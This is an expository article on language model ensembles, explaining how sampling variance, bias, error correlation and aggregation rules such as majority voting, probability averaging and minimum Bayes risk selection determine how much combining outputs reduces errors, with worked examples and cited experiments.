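# Language model ensembles: error variance, shared mistakes and bounds on the probability of failure

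## What is combined, and what it means for errors to vary

A language model ensemble puts the same question to several language models, or to one model several times, and merges the answers into a single output. People build ensembles because some of the mistakes language models make differ from one attempt to the next. A majority vote over five attempts corrects a mistake that only one of them makes, but if all five make the same mistake, the vote returns it, and the agreement makes it look more trustworthy. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on how much its mistakes coincide, as well as on how many attempts it merges.

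The members of an ensemble are the things it combines. The aggregation rule is the method for turning their outputs into one, such as averaging or majority vote.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a customer-support system with only four possible next tokens. From scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, softmax gives a probability of 0.637 to looking up the order, 0.202 to escalating the case, 0.142 to asking for clarification and 0.019 to denying the request. The software then draws one of the four at random according to these probabilities. Two runs of this step will pick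 different tokens about 53% of the time. The model computes its next scores from the text so far, including the chosen token, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. In the same toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token's probability from 0.637 to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. At temperature zero, the software normally skips the draw and always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

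Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and that order depends partly on which requests the hardware is processing together. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, these differences can change which token is chosen when the top two have nearly equal scores. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes most of the nondeterminism of model services to changes in server load, which in turn change the batch size. This matters mainly for measurement. Two runs at temperature zero may differ, and if they agree, that is evidence of low variation but not evidence that the answer is right.

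### Three kinds of member

The simplest ensemble samples several answers from one model and picks the most common one. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the example of finding the probability that exactly one of three fair coin flips lands heads. Two sampled chains of reasoning give 3/8 and a third miscounts the outcomes and gives 1/3, so the majority answer is 3/8, which is correct. Developers can also reword the prompt between samples to make the answers more varied. Xiao and Zhu note that stronger models may produce much the same output for similar prompts, in which case the gain is modest.

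The members can also be different models. In *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tekin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one component to pick a few language models from a pool for each query, favouring models whose errors do not coincide. A second component then resolves disagreements among the chosen models.

Parallel streams are less familiar, because the combining happens inside a single model. In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025) run several copies of the same input through one model in parallel, each with a different learned prefix. A small network computes a weight for each stream, and the model's prediction of the next token is the weighted sum of the streams' outputs. Each stream adds about 0.2% to the parameters. Chen and colleagues point out that this is still an ensemble whose members share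 most of their parameters. In their analysis, streams with perfectly correlated errors do no better than a single stream.

Repeated samples share every weight of the model and usually every word of the prompt. Streams share nearly every weight. Different models share no weights, but it would be a mistake to treat them as independent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that models of similar overall accuracy tend to do well and badly on the same individual questions.

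### Errors that repeat and errors that change

The error rate is the share of questions that a member or an ensemble gets wrong. A model that misses 100 of 1,000 questions has an error rate of 10%. Statisticians call a plain average like this a first-moment quantity.

Bias measures the part of an error that repeats at every attempt, and variance measures the part that changes. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and a model replies 104 half of the time and 108 the other half. Its average reply is 106, so the bias is 6. Each reply is 2 away from that average, so the variance, which is the mean squared distance from the average, is 4. The second moment of the error is the expected square of the error. Here the errors are 4 and 8, so the second moment is the mean of 16 and 64, which is 40. This equals the squared bias of 36 plus the variance of 4. Averaging a very large number of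 replies would remove the variance but not the bias.

When several members are averaged, the second moment also depends on how their errors are correlated. Without the bias in the example, each of two members errs by +2 or −2 with equal probability. If their errors are independent, their average is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its second moment is 2, compared with 4 for a single member. If they always err in the same direction, the second moment stays at 4.

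Error correlation measures how much two members' errors overlap, on a scale from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If two members each get 10% of questions wrong, they would both be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors were independent, and on 10% if their errors were identical. If they are both wrong on 55 of 1,000 questions, or 5.5%, the correlation is 0.5, because 5.5% is halfway between 1% and 10%.

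The tail probability is the chance that the error is at least as large as a stated tolerance. With replies of 104 and 108 and a tolerance of 7, this probability is one half. A tail bound is a proved upper limit on the tail probability.

Multiple-choice answers are not numbers that can be averaged, so the definitions of bias and variance need adapting. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes bias as a tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance as a tendency to pick inconsistently among the options. Some formulas for these quantities use the average prediction, and others use the modal answer, the one the model gives most often under repeated sampling. Classical statistics measures bias and variance by retraining a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and look at how its outputs change over repeated attempts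 at the same task, which is the variation that an ensemble of samples can use.

Hägele and colleagues tested combining by drawing 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and averaging the model's probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. As the theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and the bias did not change. They also found that the longer models reason or act, the larger the share of their error that comes from variance. This seems to favor ensembles, but Hägele and colleagues note that a system that acts in the world can seldom undo its actions and try again.

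### Two systems with the same error rate

Two systems that answer yes-or-no questions can both have a 10% error rate but err in different ways. System A has a 10% chance of being wrong on each attempt at any question, independently of its other attempts. System B always gets the same 100 questions out of 1,000 wrong and the other 900 right. The systems are hard to tell apart from a single test run, but they differ when runs are repeated and combined.

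| Out of 1,000 questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in one run | about 100 | 100 |
| Answered differently in two runs | about 180 | 0 |
| Wrong in both of two runs | about 10 | 100 |
| Error correlation between two runs | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong after a majority vote of three | about 28 | 100 |
| Wrong after a majority vote of five | about 9 | 100 |

Voting quickly and greatly reduces System A's error rate but doesn't reduce System B's at all. B's entire error rate is an error floor, the part that remains however many members the ensemble has.

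Wang's way of splitting the variance shows how the two systems differ. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0, the total variance of the scores is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both systems. This total is the sum of the variance among answers to the same question and the variance in difficulty between questions. All of it is within questions for System A and between questions for System B. Averaging over attempts reduces only the variance within questions.

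System B also shows that the word "independent" can be ambiguous. B's attempts at a given question are conditionally independent, but trivially so, because the question already determines the result of each one. Across the whole set of questions, though, the same attempts are perfectly correlated. Real systems lie between A and B. They answer some questions correctly nearly every time, get others wrong nearly every time, and are sometimes right and sometimes wrong on many others.

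### Average error, variation between runs, and large failures

People who ask whether a system is reliable may be asking how often it is wrong, how much its result changes when someone runs it again, or how likely its error is to exceed a stated tolerance. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

System B has no variation between runs and is still wrong 10% of the time. A steady score also doesn't mean that the test has measured ability precisely. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would give the same scores. But luck in the choice of questions can move each score by about 5 either way, so the gap of 2 is very weak evidence of which model would do better on new questions.

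The average can also hide large failures. Suppose one invoice-reading program is off by 2 euros on every invoice, while another is exact on 98 invoices out of 100 and off by 100 euros on the other two. Both have an average error of 2 euros. With a tolerance of 50 euros, the first never fails and the second fails 2% of the time. The second moments of their errors do differ, at 4 for the first program and 200 for the second.

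Combining replies can reduce the variance and still make failure more likely. An example is the earlier model that replies 104 or 108 when the right answer is 100. With a tolerance of 7, one reply fails half of the time, the average of two independent replies fails a quarter of the time, and the average of very many settles at 106 and practically never fails. With a tolerance of 5, the three rates are one half, three quarters and practically always, because a single reply is sometimes within the tolerance by chance and averaging makes this less likely. Whether lower variance helps therefore depends on whether the bias is within the tolerance.

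### Where the subject comes from

The oldest result is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose jurors vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right grows with the size of the jury (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why these conditions seldom hold together. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another, but shared evidence still pushes their votes in the same direction. Fixing all the shared circumstances can restore independence, but jurors must then be right more often than wrong in every set of circumstances, including those where the evidence misleads. System B has this problem. It is right 90% of the time overall, but its attempts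 are independent only once the question is fixed, and it is always wrong on 100 of the questions.

Research on neural networks took up the idea around 1990, when Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, showed that ensembles of similar networks could reduce the error left after tuning a single one. In 1994 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave the exact relation for averaged numerical outputs: the squared error of the ensemble equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which they named ambiguity. Two members that reply 104 and 108 when the truth is 100 have an average squared error of 40 and a disagreement of 4, and their average, 106, has a squared error of 36. Identical members have no disagreement to subtract, so a million copies of one network are worth exactly one. (Tekin and colleagues,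 restating the result for language models, equate greater ambiguity with higher error correlation, which is the wrong way round.)

In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which became the standard method for language models. It samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. In October 2025 Chakrabarti and Balachundhar shifted attention from average error to the tail of the error distribution in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*. They called hallucination, the production of fabricated or unsupported statements, a "second-moment reliability problem", and derived an upper limit on its probability for a model with parallel streams. They restrict the claim to hallucinations that come from correlated errors in the model's internal representations, because more streams do not help when the model lacks the relevant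 knowledge.

### The order of the work

Someone who builds or judges an ensemble first chooses whether to combine final answers, word probabilities or whole texts, because that choice determines which errors can cancel. They then estimate the variance by running the members repeatedly on questions with known answers, and next measure joint failure by counting how often members are wrong on the same question. These measurements are the inputs for a bound on the probability of failure. Even when the bound is low on average, there can be questions like System B's hundred, so the builder then looks for errors that voting cannot remove, especially on questions where the modal answer is wrong. The builder has a sound basis for choosing the members and their number only after these steps. The last step is to test the finished ensemble on questions not used in any of these choices.

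## Choosing what to combine: final answers, word probabilities or whole texts

An ensemble can combine its members' final answers, the probabilities they give to a fixed list of answers, the probabilities they give to each next token, or their whole texts. The choice often depends on which of these outputs are available. Many models are available only through services that return text without probabilities, as Daheim, Meister and colleagues note in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025). An ensemble of such models can combine only final answers or whole texts.

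### Voting on final answers

The software has to extract the final answer from each response and put the answers into a common form before it can count votes. The choice of form can change the result. Suppose five responses to the coin-flip question end in 3/8, 0.375, 37.5%, 1/3 and 1/3. A program that compares the answers as strings returns 1/3, which has two votes. A program that converts them to numbers first returns 3/8, by three votes to two.

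Extraction can fail too, for instance when a response breaks off before its conclusion. The builder then has to decide whether to count the response as wrong or as an abstention. If such failures cluster on hard questions, dropping them makes the members seem to agree more than they do. Computer code can be compared by what it does when run. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, grade database queries by running them and comparing the output with the expected one. Differently written queries that return the same output could likewise count as the same answer in a vote.

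Even numbers of votes are inefficient because they can tie. System A has an independent 10% chance of error on each attempt. With two votes and a coin flip for ties, the result is wrong when both attempts are wrong (1%) and in half of the ties (half of 18%). That makes 10%, the same as for a single attempt. Similarly, a fourth vote leaves the error rate at the 2.8% reached with three. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, note that Condorcet had already noticed this exception to his theorem. With more than two possible answers, odd numbers of votes can also tie, for example 2–2–1.

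### Averaging probabilities over a fixed set of answers

A vote ignores confidence, so a member that gives its answer a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one that gives 0.99. If the question comes with a list of options, the ensemble can instead average the members' probabilities for each option and return the option with the highest average. This requires every member to report probabilities for the same options.

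Averaging comes with a guarantee about log loss, a standard measure of how good probabilities are. The log loss on a question is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer. It is 0 for a probability of 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The curve −ln *p* is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never runs below it. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. For *K* members this gives:

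−ln((*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ)/*K*) ≤ (−ln *p*₁ − … − ln *p*ₖ)/*K*

For example, if two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct answer, their log losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with a mean of 1.204. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.693. The guarantee is only that the ensemble's loss is no higher than the members' mean loss, and here the better member alone has a much lower loss than the ensemble.

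Mattei and Garreau extend the argument to growing ensembles. If the loss is convex and the members are interchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, adding members never increases the expected loss. This isn't guaranteed in general for non-convex losses. The rate of wrong answers isn't convex because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the point where the correct answer no longer ranks first.

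Averaging probabilities can make an ensemble wrong even when most of its members are right. Suppose three members give the correct answer to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Two of the three are right, but the average is 0.373, so the ensemble is wrong. The log loss still improves, from a mean of 1.216 for the members to 0.985 for the ensemble. Now take three such questions, with a different member giving the 0.10 each time. Every member gets two of the three right, the averaging ensemble gets none right, and a majority vote gets all three right. If the probabilities are instead 0.49, 0.49 and 0.90, averaging gives the right answer and a majority vote gives the wrong one. Averaging is therefore the better choice when highly confident members are usually right.

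Mattei and Garreau trained a small neural network to tell melanomas from benign growths in skin images, and averaged its predictions over runs in which random parts of the network were switched off. The log loss fell steadily as they added runs, but accuracy had no clear trend overall, because it rose on images where the average of very many runs was right and fell on the others.

If an ensemble draws its answer at random from the averaged probabilities, its chance of being correct is exactly the mean of its members' chances, so members that are right 70% and 90% of the time give an ensemble that is right 80% of the time. Chan and colleagues prove this for averages over whole texts. To beat its better member, an averaging ensemble has to pick the answer with the highest averaged probability instead of drawing one.

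### Averaging next-token probabilities

Longer outputs have no list of options to choose from, but the members can still combine their probabilities one token at a time. Each member computes probabilities for the next token, the software averages them and chooses a token, and every member continues from the text with that token added. Parallel streams inside one model also merge before each token, but they share a vocabulary, which separate models may not. The members have to run in step, which takes a lot of memory or a lot of communication between machines.

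Averaging token by token can give different results from averaging over whole texts. Suppose member A always writes "open on Saturday, closed on Sunday" about a shop, and member B always writes "open on Sunday, closed on Saturday". Suppose also that A names Sunday as the closing day and B names Saturday, whichever opening day is already written. Averaging over whole texts gives each sentence a probability of one half. Averaging by token gives each day a probability of one half as the opening day and, independently, one half as the closing day. Half of the time, the ensemble therefore writes that the shop is open and closed on the same day, which neither member would write on its own.

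The discrepancy comes from the weights. After "open on Saturday", a correct average over texts would give A all the weight, because B gives those words zero probability. In general, each member's weight should be proportional to the probability it gave to the text so far, but token-level averaging keeps the weights equal at every token. In Daheim and colleagues' terms, token-level averaging computes a product of expectations, while averaging over texts computes an expectation of products.

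The Jensen argument also applies to averaging token probabilities, but only for scoring a given text. The inequality holds at each token and the log losses add up, so the ensemble's log loss on the text is no higher than the average of its members' log losses. The texts that the ensemble writes can still be inconsistent.

It is easy to sample from the true average over texts by picking a member at random and letting it write the whole text, but this gains nothing over using the members one at a time. Chan and colleagues therefore also study rules that favour texts on which the members agree, such as multiplying the members' probabilities for a text or taking the lowest of them. The results of both rules have to be rescaled to sum to one over all possible texts, which is not feasible to compute exactly.

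Applying such a rule token by token distorts it badly. Chan and colleagues gave the small model GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the resulting probabilities to find people who are both. The token-level version gave higher scores to bland endings such as "a great guy", because their opening words are likely under both prompts, while the text-level version gave higher scores to names like Carl Sagan. As a check, they scored the same 200 endings under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the text-level scores, but only 0.090 with the token-level scores.

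The proposed remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, approximates the text-level distribution. The software writes several partial texts at once and gives each a weight that corrects for the difference between the distribution it sampled from and the target distribution. When a few texts hold most of the weight, it drops texts with low weights and copies those with high weights. On a word-sorting task with Llama 3.1 8B, two prompts scored 37.1% and 35.9% on their own. Averaging their probabilities scored 37.5%, multiplying them 41.2% and taking the minimum 43.2%. But on the multiple-choice test MMLU, no rule beat the better prompt for any of the three models. On grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5 7B, one prompt scored 84.8% and the other 66.8%, while multiplying their probabilities scored 77.2%. These tests used 100 questions per task and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, none of them specialised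 reasoning models.

### Mismatched tokenisers and long outputs

Different models usually split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities are for different sets of tokens. Several methods translate one model's vocabulary into another's, but they sometimes match tokens wrongly. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, give an example from a question whose answer is "epinephrine". After "epineph", the assisting model's next token was "rine". The translation matched it to an "r" with a space before it, and the ensemble wrote "epineph rine", which was marked wrong.

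Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, describe how a mismatch between tokenisers can spoil the rest of a text. One model may build the name "Sofia" from "So" and another token, while a second model has a single token for the whole name. If the ensemble chooses "So", the second model has to continue from a fragment that its own tokeniser would not produce there. It may then predict a garbled character, and once that is in the text, more can follow. The risk grows with the length of the answer. If each token had a 0.1% chance of starting such a failure, independently of the others, 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one.

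In their experiments, averaging at every token did little harm when the models answered multiple-choice questions directly. InternLM3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B together scored 69.4%, against 68.9% for the better of the two. When the models reasoned in writing first, the ensemble scored 73.4% and the better model alone 76.9%. On MATH500, a set of competition problems with long solutions, the results differed greatly between combinations:

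| Members | Best member alone | Averaging at every token | Averaging at selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 + Qwen2.5 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5 + EXAONE 3.5 | 72.8% | 43.4% | 76.4% |
| InternLM3 + EXAONE 3.5 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| All three | 74.8% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2 + Llama 3.1 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 55.6% |

The last column shows the method Yun and colleagues propose. One model drafts five tokens at a time and the others check them in a single pass. The ensemble averages only where the preceding token ends at a boundary that all the tokenisers share and the members do not already agree clearly enough. In the first four rows, it averaged at fewer than 5% of tokens.

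Differences in how models split words into tokens probably don't explain all of the loss. Any two of InternLM3, Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5 split only about 40% to 60% of common English words the same way, yet the losses for the three pairs range from 1.2 to 29.4 points. Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 split more than 99% of the words identically, but averaging their probabilities at every token still lowered the score on a set of grade-school mathematics problems by 5.9 points.

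Adding a model to an ensemble can also lower its accuracy. Zeng and colleagues tested ensembles on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where the best single model scored 72.1%. They compared four ways of translating between the models' vocabularies, and all four scored lower with three models than with two. One fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, although the third model had almost the same accuracy as the second. Its three-model score rose to 73.6% when they gave less weight to tokens on which a model departs far from the average, and to models that are unsure or often disagree with the others.

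Chan and colleagues avoid translation by working with bytes, the units in which computers store characters. For each model, they add up the probabilities of the token sequences that spell the same string, using an approximation to keep the computation manageable. Their byte-level ensembles were slow, taking 76 to 155 seconds per answer, compared with about 0.3 seconds for one model and about 5 for the token-level version of the same method.

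### Selecting one of several texts

Two summaries of the same article are almost never identical, so in a majority vote each would get one vote. Summaries also can't be averaged, so their variance can't be calculated by subtracting the average from each one. Voting on open-ended text therefore requires a criterion for when two outputs count as the same answer, and measuring variance requires a distance between outputs.

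A distance between texts is enough to define a kind of variance for them. For numbers, the variance equals half the mean squared difference between two independent draws. Two replies from the model that replies 104 or 108 with equal probability differ by 0 half the time and by 4 half the time, so the mean squared difference is 8 and the variance is 4, as before. This formula doesn't require averaging the replies themselves, so it also works for texts, with a distance in place of the difference. But the result depends on which distance is used. For example, a distance based on word overlap is small between "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe", even though they contradict each other.

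Minimum Bayes risk decoding scores every sampled text by its average similarity to the other samples and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose summaries A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C of 0.7, and B and C of 0.3. The averages are 0.75 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.5 for C, so the method returns A. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the method is equivalent to voting. In *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) credit earlier work with showing that self-consistency is a case of minimum Bayes risk decoding.

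Selection can only return a text that a member has written. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a tractable way to aggregate raw language, and proposes converting responses to a structured form in which the best compromise can be computed. For example, an ensemble whose members reply 104 and 108 can then return 106, which neither member wrote.

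Selection works across different models and needs no probabilities. Daheim and colleagues tested it on German-to-English translation, with ten outputs per model. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with a reference translation. Single models averaged 24.6. Pooling the outputs of three models and comparing them all with one another raised the score to 29.1, but took 900 comparisons instead of the 100 needed for a single model. Comparing each output only with others from the same model took 300 comparisons and gave 26.5.

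The pooled ensemble also had three times as many candidates, so some of the gain may have come from the extra candidates rather than from using different models. In another experiment, Daheim and colleagues gave every method 1,600 comparisons. On English-to-German translation, one network scored 24.3, four variants drawn from a single training run also scored 24.3, and four separately trained networks scored 24.7.

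### What the guarantees for selection cover

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, derive a bound on regret, the amount by which the selected text falls short of the best possible one in average similarity to what humans would write. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 3√(ln(1/δ)/*n*) + 36√(*d* ln *d*)/*n* + 2*W*

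Here *n* is the number of samples and *d* is the number of dimensions of the embedding, the list of numbers used to compare texts for similarity. *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of texts and the human one. It measures how much probability would have to move between texts, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For large *n*, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many samples. More samples do not reduce *W*, so it acts as a bias.

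The bound explains the trend better than it predicts actual quality. With 768 dimensions (a common size), 100 samples and 95% confidence, the first term is 0.52 and the second is about 26, although regret can never exceed 1. Even with *W* at zero, the bound drops below 1 only at nearly 3,000 samples. It also assumes that similarity is an inner product of embeddings (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Ichihara and colleagues note that this excludes COMET and MetricX, two leading translation measures. The derivation also requires the best possible text to be among the candidates, which sampling does not ensure.

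Kamigaito and colleagues apply Krogh and Vedelsby's relation between error and disagreement to choosing one text from several candidates. The selection method estimates a candidate's quality by comparing it with each sampled text, then averages the estimates. The researchers prove that adding samples does not guarantee a better choice, though under a conditional independence assumption it cannot reduce the samples' information about the best candidate.

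In tests by Kamigaito and colleagues, going from 4 to 64 reference samples raised the score on one image-captioning task from 42.9 to 48.6. On English-to-German translation, the score rose only from 85.7 to 85.9, and eight samples were enough to reach 85.9. They used the same measure to select the texts and to score the results, so these figures may overstate the improvement a human reader would notice.

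### Grouping by meaning and writing a new text

Another option is to have a language model group the responses that mean the same and return one from the largest group. This makes voting possible again, but judging every pair separately takes many model calls, since 10 responses make 45 pairs and 64 make 2,016. The judgements can also be inconsistent. The model may match "spring 1912" with "April 1912", and "April 1912" with "15 April 1912", but not the first with the last. The groups then depend on the order of comparison. If the model regularly misses a certain kind of difference, such as a changed dosage, it will put right and wrong responses in the same group however many responses there are.

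A model can also read all the responses and write a new one. Unlike selection, this can combine a correct date from one response with a correct name from another. But the result is not a mathematical average, so the guarantees for averaging do not apply, and the writing model can add new mistakes. Yun and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, report that such a model often does worse than a majority vote, so voting is the better default when a task has a short final answer that software can extract.

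## How far averaging lowers the variance

A majority vote can be treated as an average. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0, the average score on a question is the share of members that got it wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the vote fails when this share is above one half. The variance of an average therefore matters for votes as well as for averaged numbers and probabilities.

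### The variance of an average

Suppose an ensemble has *m* members, each member's output has the same variance *s*², and the mean correlation between two members is *r*. The covariance of two members, which measures how far they vary together, is their correlation times *s*². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of each member with every other. That makes *m* terms of *s*² and *m*(*m* − 1) terms that average *rs*². Dividing the sum by *m* to get the average divides its variance by *m*²:

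variance of the average = (*ms*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*rs*²)/*m*² = *s*²((1 − *r*)/*m* + *r*)

If *r* is 0, the variance of the average is *s*²/*m*, so ten members have a tenth of the variance of one. If *r* is positive, the first term still shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the second does not change, so the variance never falls below *rs*². With *r* at 0.2, five members reduce the variance to 36% of its original value, and a thousand members reduce it only to about 20%.

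Lecture notes on tree ensembles from Carnegie Mellon University derive the formula in the same way and add a limit on negative correlation. A variance cannot be negative, so *r* cannot be below −1/(*m* − 1). Two members can have exactly opposite errors, but the mean correlation among nine members cannot be below −0.125, and the limit approaches zero as the ensemble grows.

Averaging works well for decision trees. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a random resample of the same data. To lower *r*, each branch can use only a random selection of the variables. *Random Forests*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, gives the typical correlation between resampled trees as 0.05 or lower, so averaging can remove about 95% of their variance. If the members are simple means of the resampled data, the correlation is about 0.5. Averaging then removes only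 the noise that the resampling added, and the result is no better than the mean of the original data.

### The effective number of votes

An average of *k* independent members would have a variance of *s*²/*k*. Setting this equal to the variance of the real ensemble and solving for *k* gives the effective number of votes:

*k* = *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

As *m* grows, *k* approaches 1/*r*. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people in each household, because people who live together tend to give similar answers.

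| Correlation *r* | 3 members | 9 members | 100 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.43 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row is not far-fetched for language models: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a panel of nine at 2.18 effective votes.

The effective number describes only the variance of the average. Treating the ensemble as *k* independent members can give the wrong error rate for a majority vote, because that rate depends on the whole distribution of the number of wrong votes.

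### What happens to the bias

Averaging samples from one model leaves its bias unchanged, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Different models can have different biases, and the bias of their average is the mean of those biases. If one model is 6 too high on average and another is 4 too low, their average is 1 too high, because biases with opposite signs partly cancel.

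Tekin and colleagues use a more general formula for members with different biases and variances. The expected squared error of an ensemble of *m* equally weighted members is the square of the mean bias, plus 1/*m* times the mean variance, plus (1 − 1/*m*) times the mean covariance. (Their printed equation leaves out the square on the bias.) The formula also shows that averaging can give a larger error than using the best member alone. If two independent, unbiased members have variances of 1 and 9, their average has a variance of 2.5, which is half their mean variance but 2.5 times the variance of the better member.

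### Why independent samples are correlated over a set of questions

As with System B, attempts that are independent on each question can still be correlated across a set of questions, because some questions are harder than others. If one attempt is wrong, the question is more likely to be hard, so the next attempt is more likely to be wrong too.

Statisticians call the split of the variance into a part within questions and a part between them the law of total variance. Let *p* be the model's error rate on a question, which differs from question to question. A score of 0 or 1 has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) within the question, and its mean is *p*, so

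mean *p* × (1 − mean *p*) = mean of *p*(1 − *p*) + Var(*p*)

The correlation follows from the chance that two attempts are both wrong. On a given question this is *p*², because the attempts are independent there, and over the whole set it is the mean of *p*². Attempts that were independent over the whole set would both be wrong with a probability of (mean *p*)². The difference between the two is the covariance, and it equals Var(*p*). Dividing by the variance of one attempt gives:

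*r* = Var(*p*)/(mean *p* × (1 − mean *p*))

This gives a correlation of 0 for System A, where *p* is always 0.1, and 1 for System B, where *p* is always 0 or 1. The correlation of repeated samples can't be negative, because Var(*p*) can't be.

### An example: 80% easier and 20% harder questions

Suppose a model's error rate *p* is 10% on each of 80% of the questions and 80% on each of the rest. Its mean error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. The mean of *p*² is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.136, so Var(*p*) is 0.136 − 0.24² = 0.0784. The variance of one attempt is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824. The correlation between attempts at the same question is 0.0784/0.1824, or about 0.43. Since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.43) is about two, averaging nine votes lowers the variance about as much as averaging two independent votes.

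| | 800 easier questions | 200 harder questions | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in one attempt | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Wrong in both of two attempts | 8 | 128 | 136 |
| Variance of one score | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.182 |
| Variance of the average of nine scores | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.090 |
| Effective number of votes out of nine | 9 | 9 | 2.0 |

Nine attempts are worth nine independent votes within either group, but only two over the whole set, because when a question's group is unknown, the votes mostly show which group it belongs to. With more attempts, the share of wrong answers on a question approaches 10% or 80%, depending on its group. The variance between those two values is the 0.0784 that remains however many attempts are averaged. The error rate of a majority vote also has a limit, about 20%, because the majority is usually wrong on the harder questions.

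The value of *r* depends on both the model and the question set. If 5% of the questions were of the harder kind, the same model would have a correlation of about 0.2, and nine votes would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. If half were, the correlation would be about 0.49. An estimate of *r* from one set of questions can therefore be far off for a different mix, even if the model has not changed.

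### Measuring the share of error that comes from variance

In the test of o4-mini described earlier, Hägele and colleagues found that the variance fell in inverse proportion to ensemble size, with no sign of a limit at *rs*². This is consistent with the example, because they computed the variance separately for each question, where samples are independent. Differences in difficulty then show up as bias. For each question, they formed ten ensembles of equal size without reusing any answers, so 320 answers allowed ensembles of up to 32.

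Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the sum of the variances over all questions divided by the sum of the errors. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 if its average behaviour is correct and all of the error is scatter around it. For coding tasks, they scored each unit test (an automatic check of the code) as passed or failed and used squared error. Applied to right and wrong answers, this splits the error rate *p* on a question into a squared bias of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). System A then has an error-incoherence of 0.9 and System B of 0. In the example with 80% easier questions, the error of 0.24 splits into 0.136 of squared bias and 0.104 of variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.43. (It is a coincidence that this is so close to *r*, which has a different numerator and denominator.)

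For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mostly split the log loss into a bias term and a variance term using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To find the model's central prediction, they average the logarithms of each option's probability across its individual predictions, convert the results back into probabilities and rescale them to sum to one. The bias term is the log loss of this central prediction. The variance term is the mean divergence from the central prediction to the individual ones.

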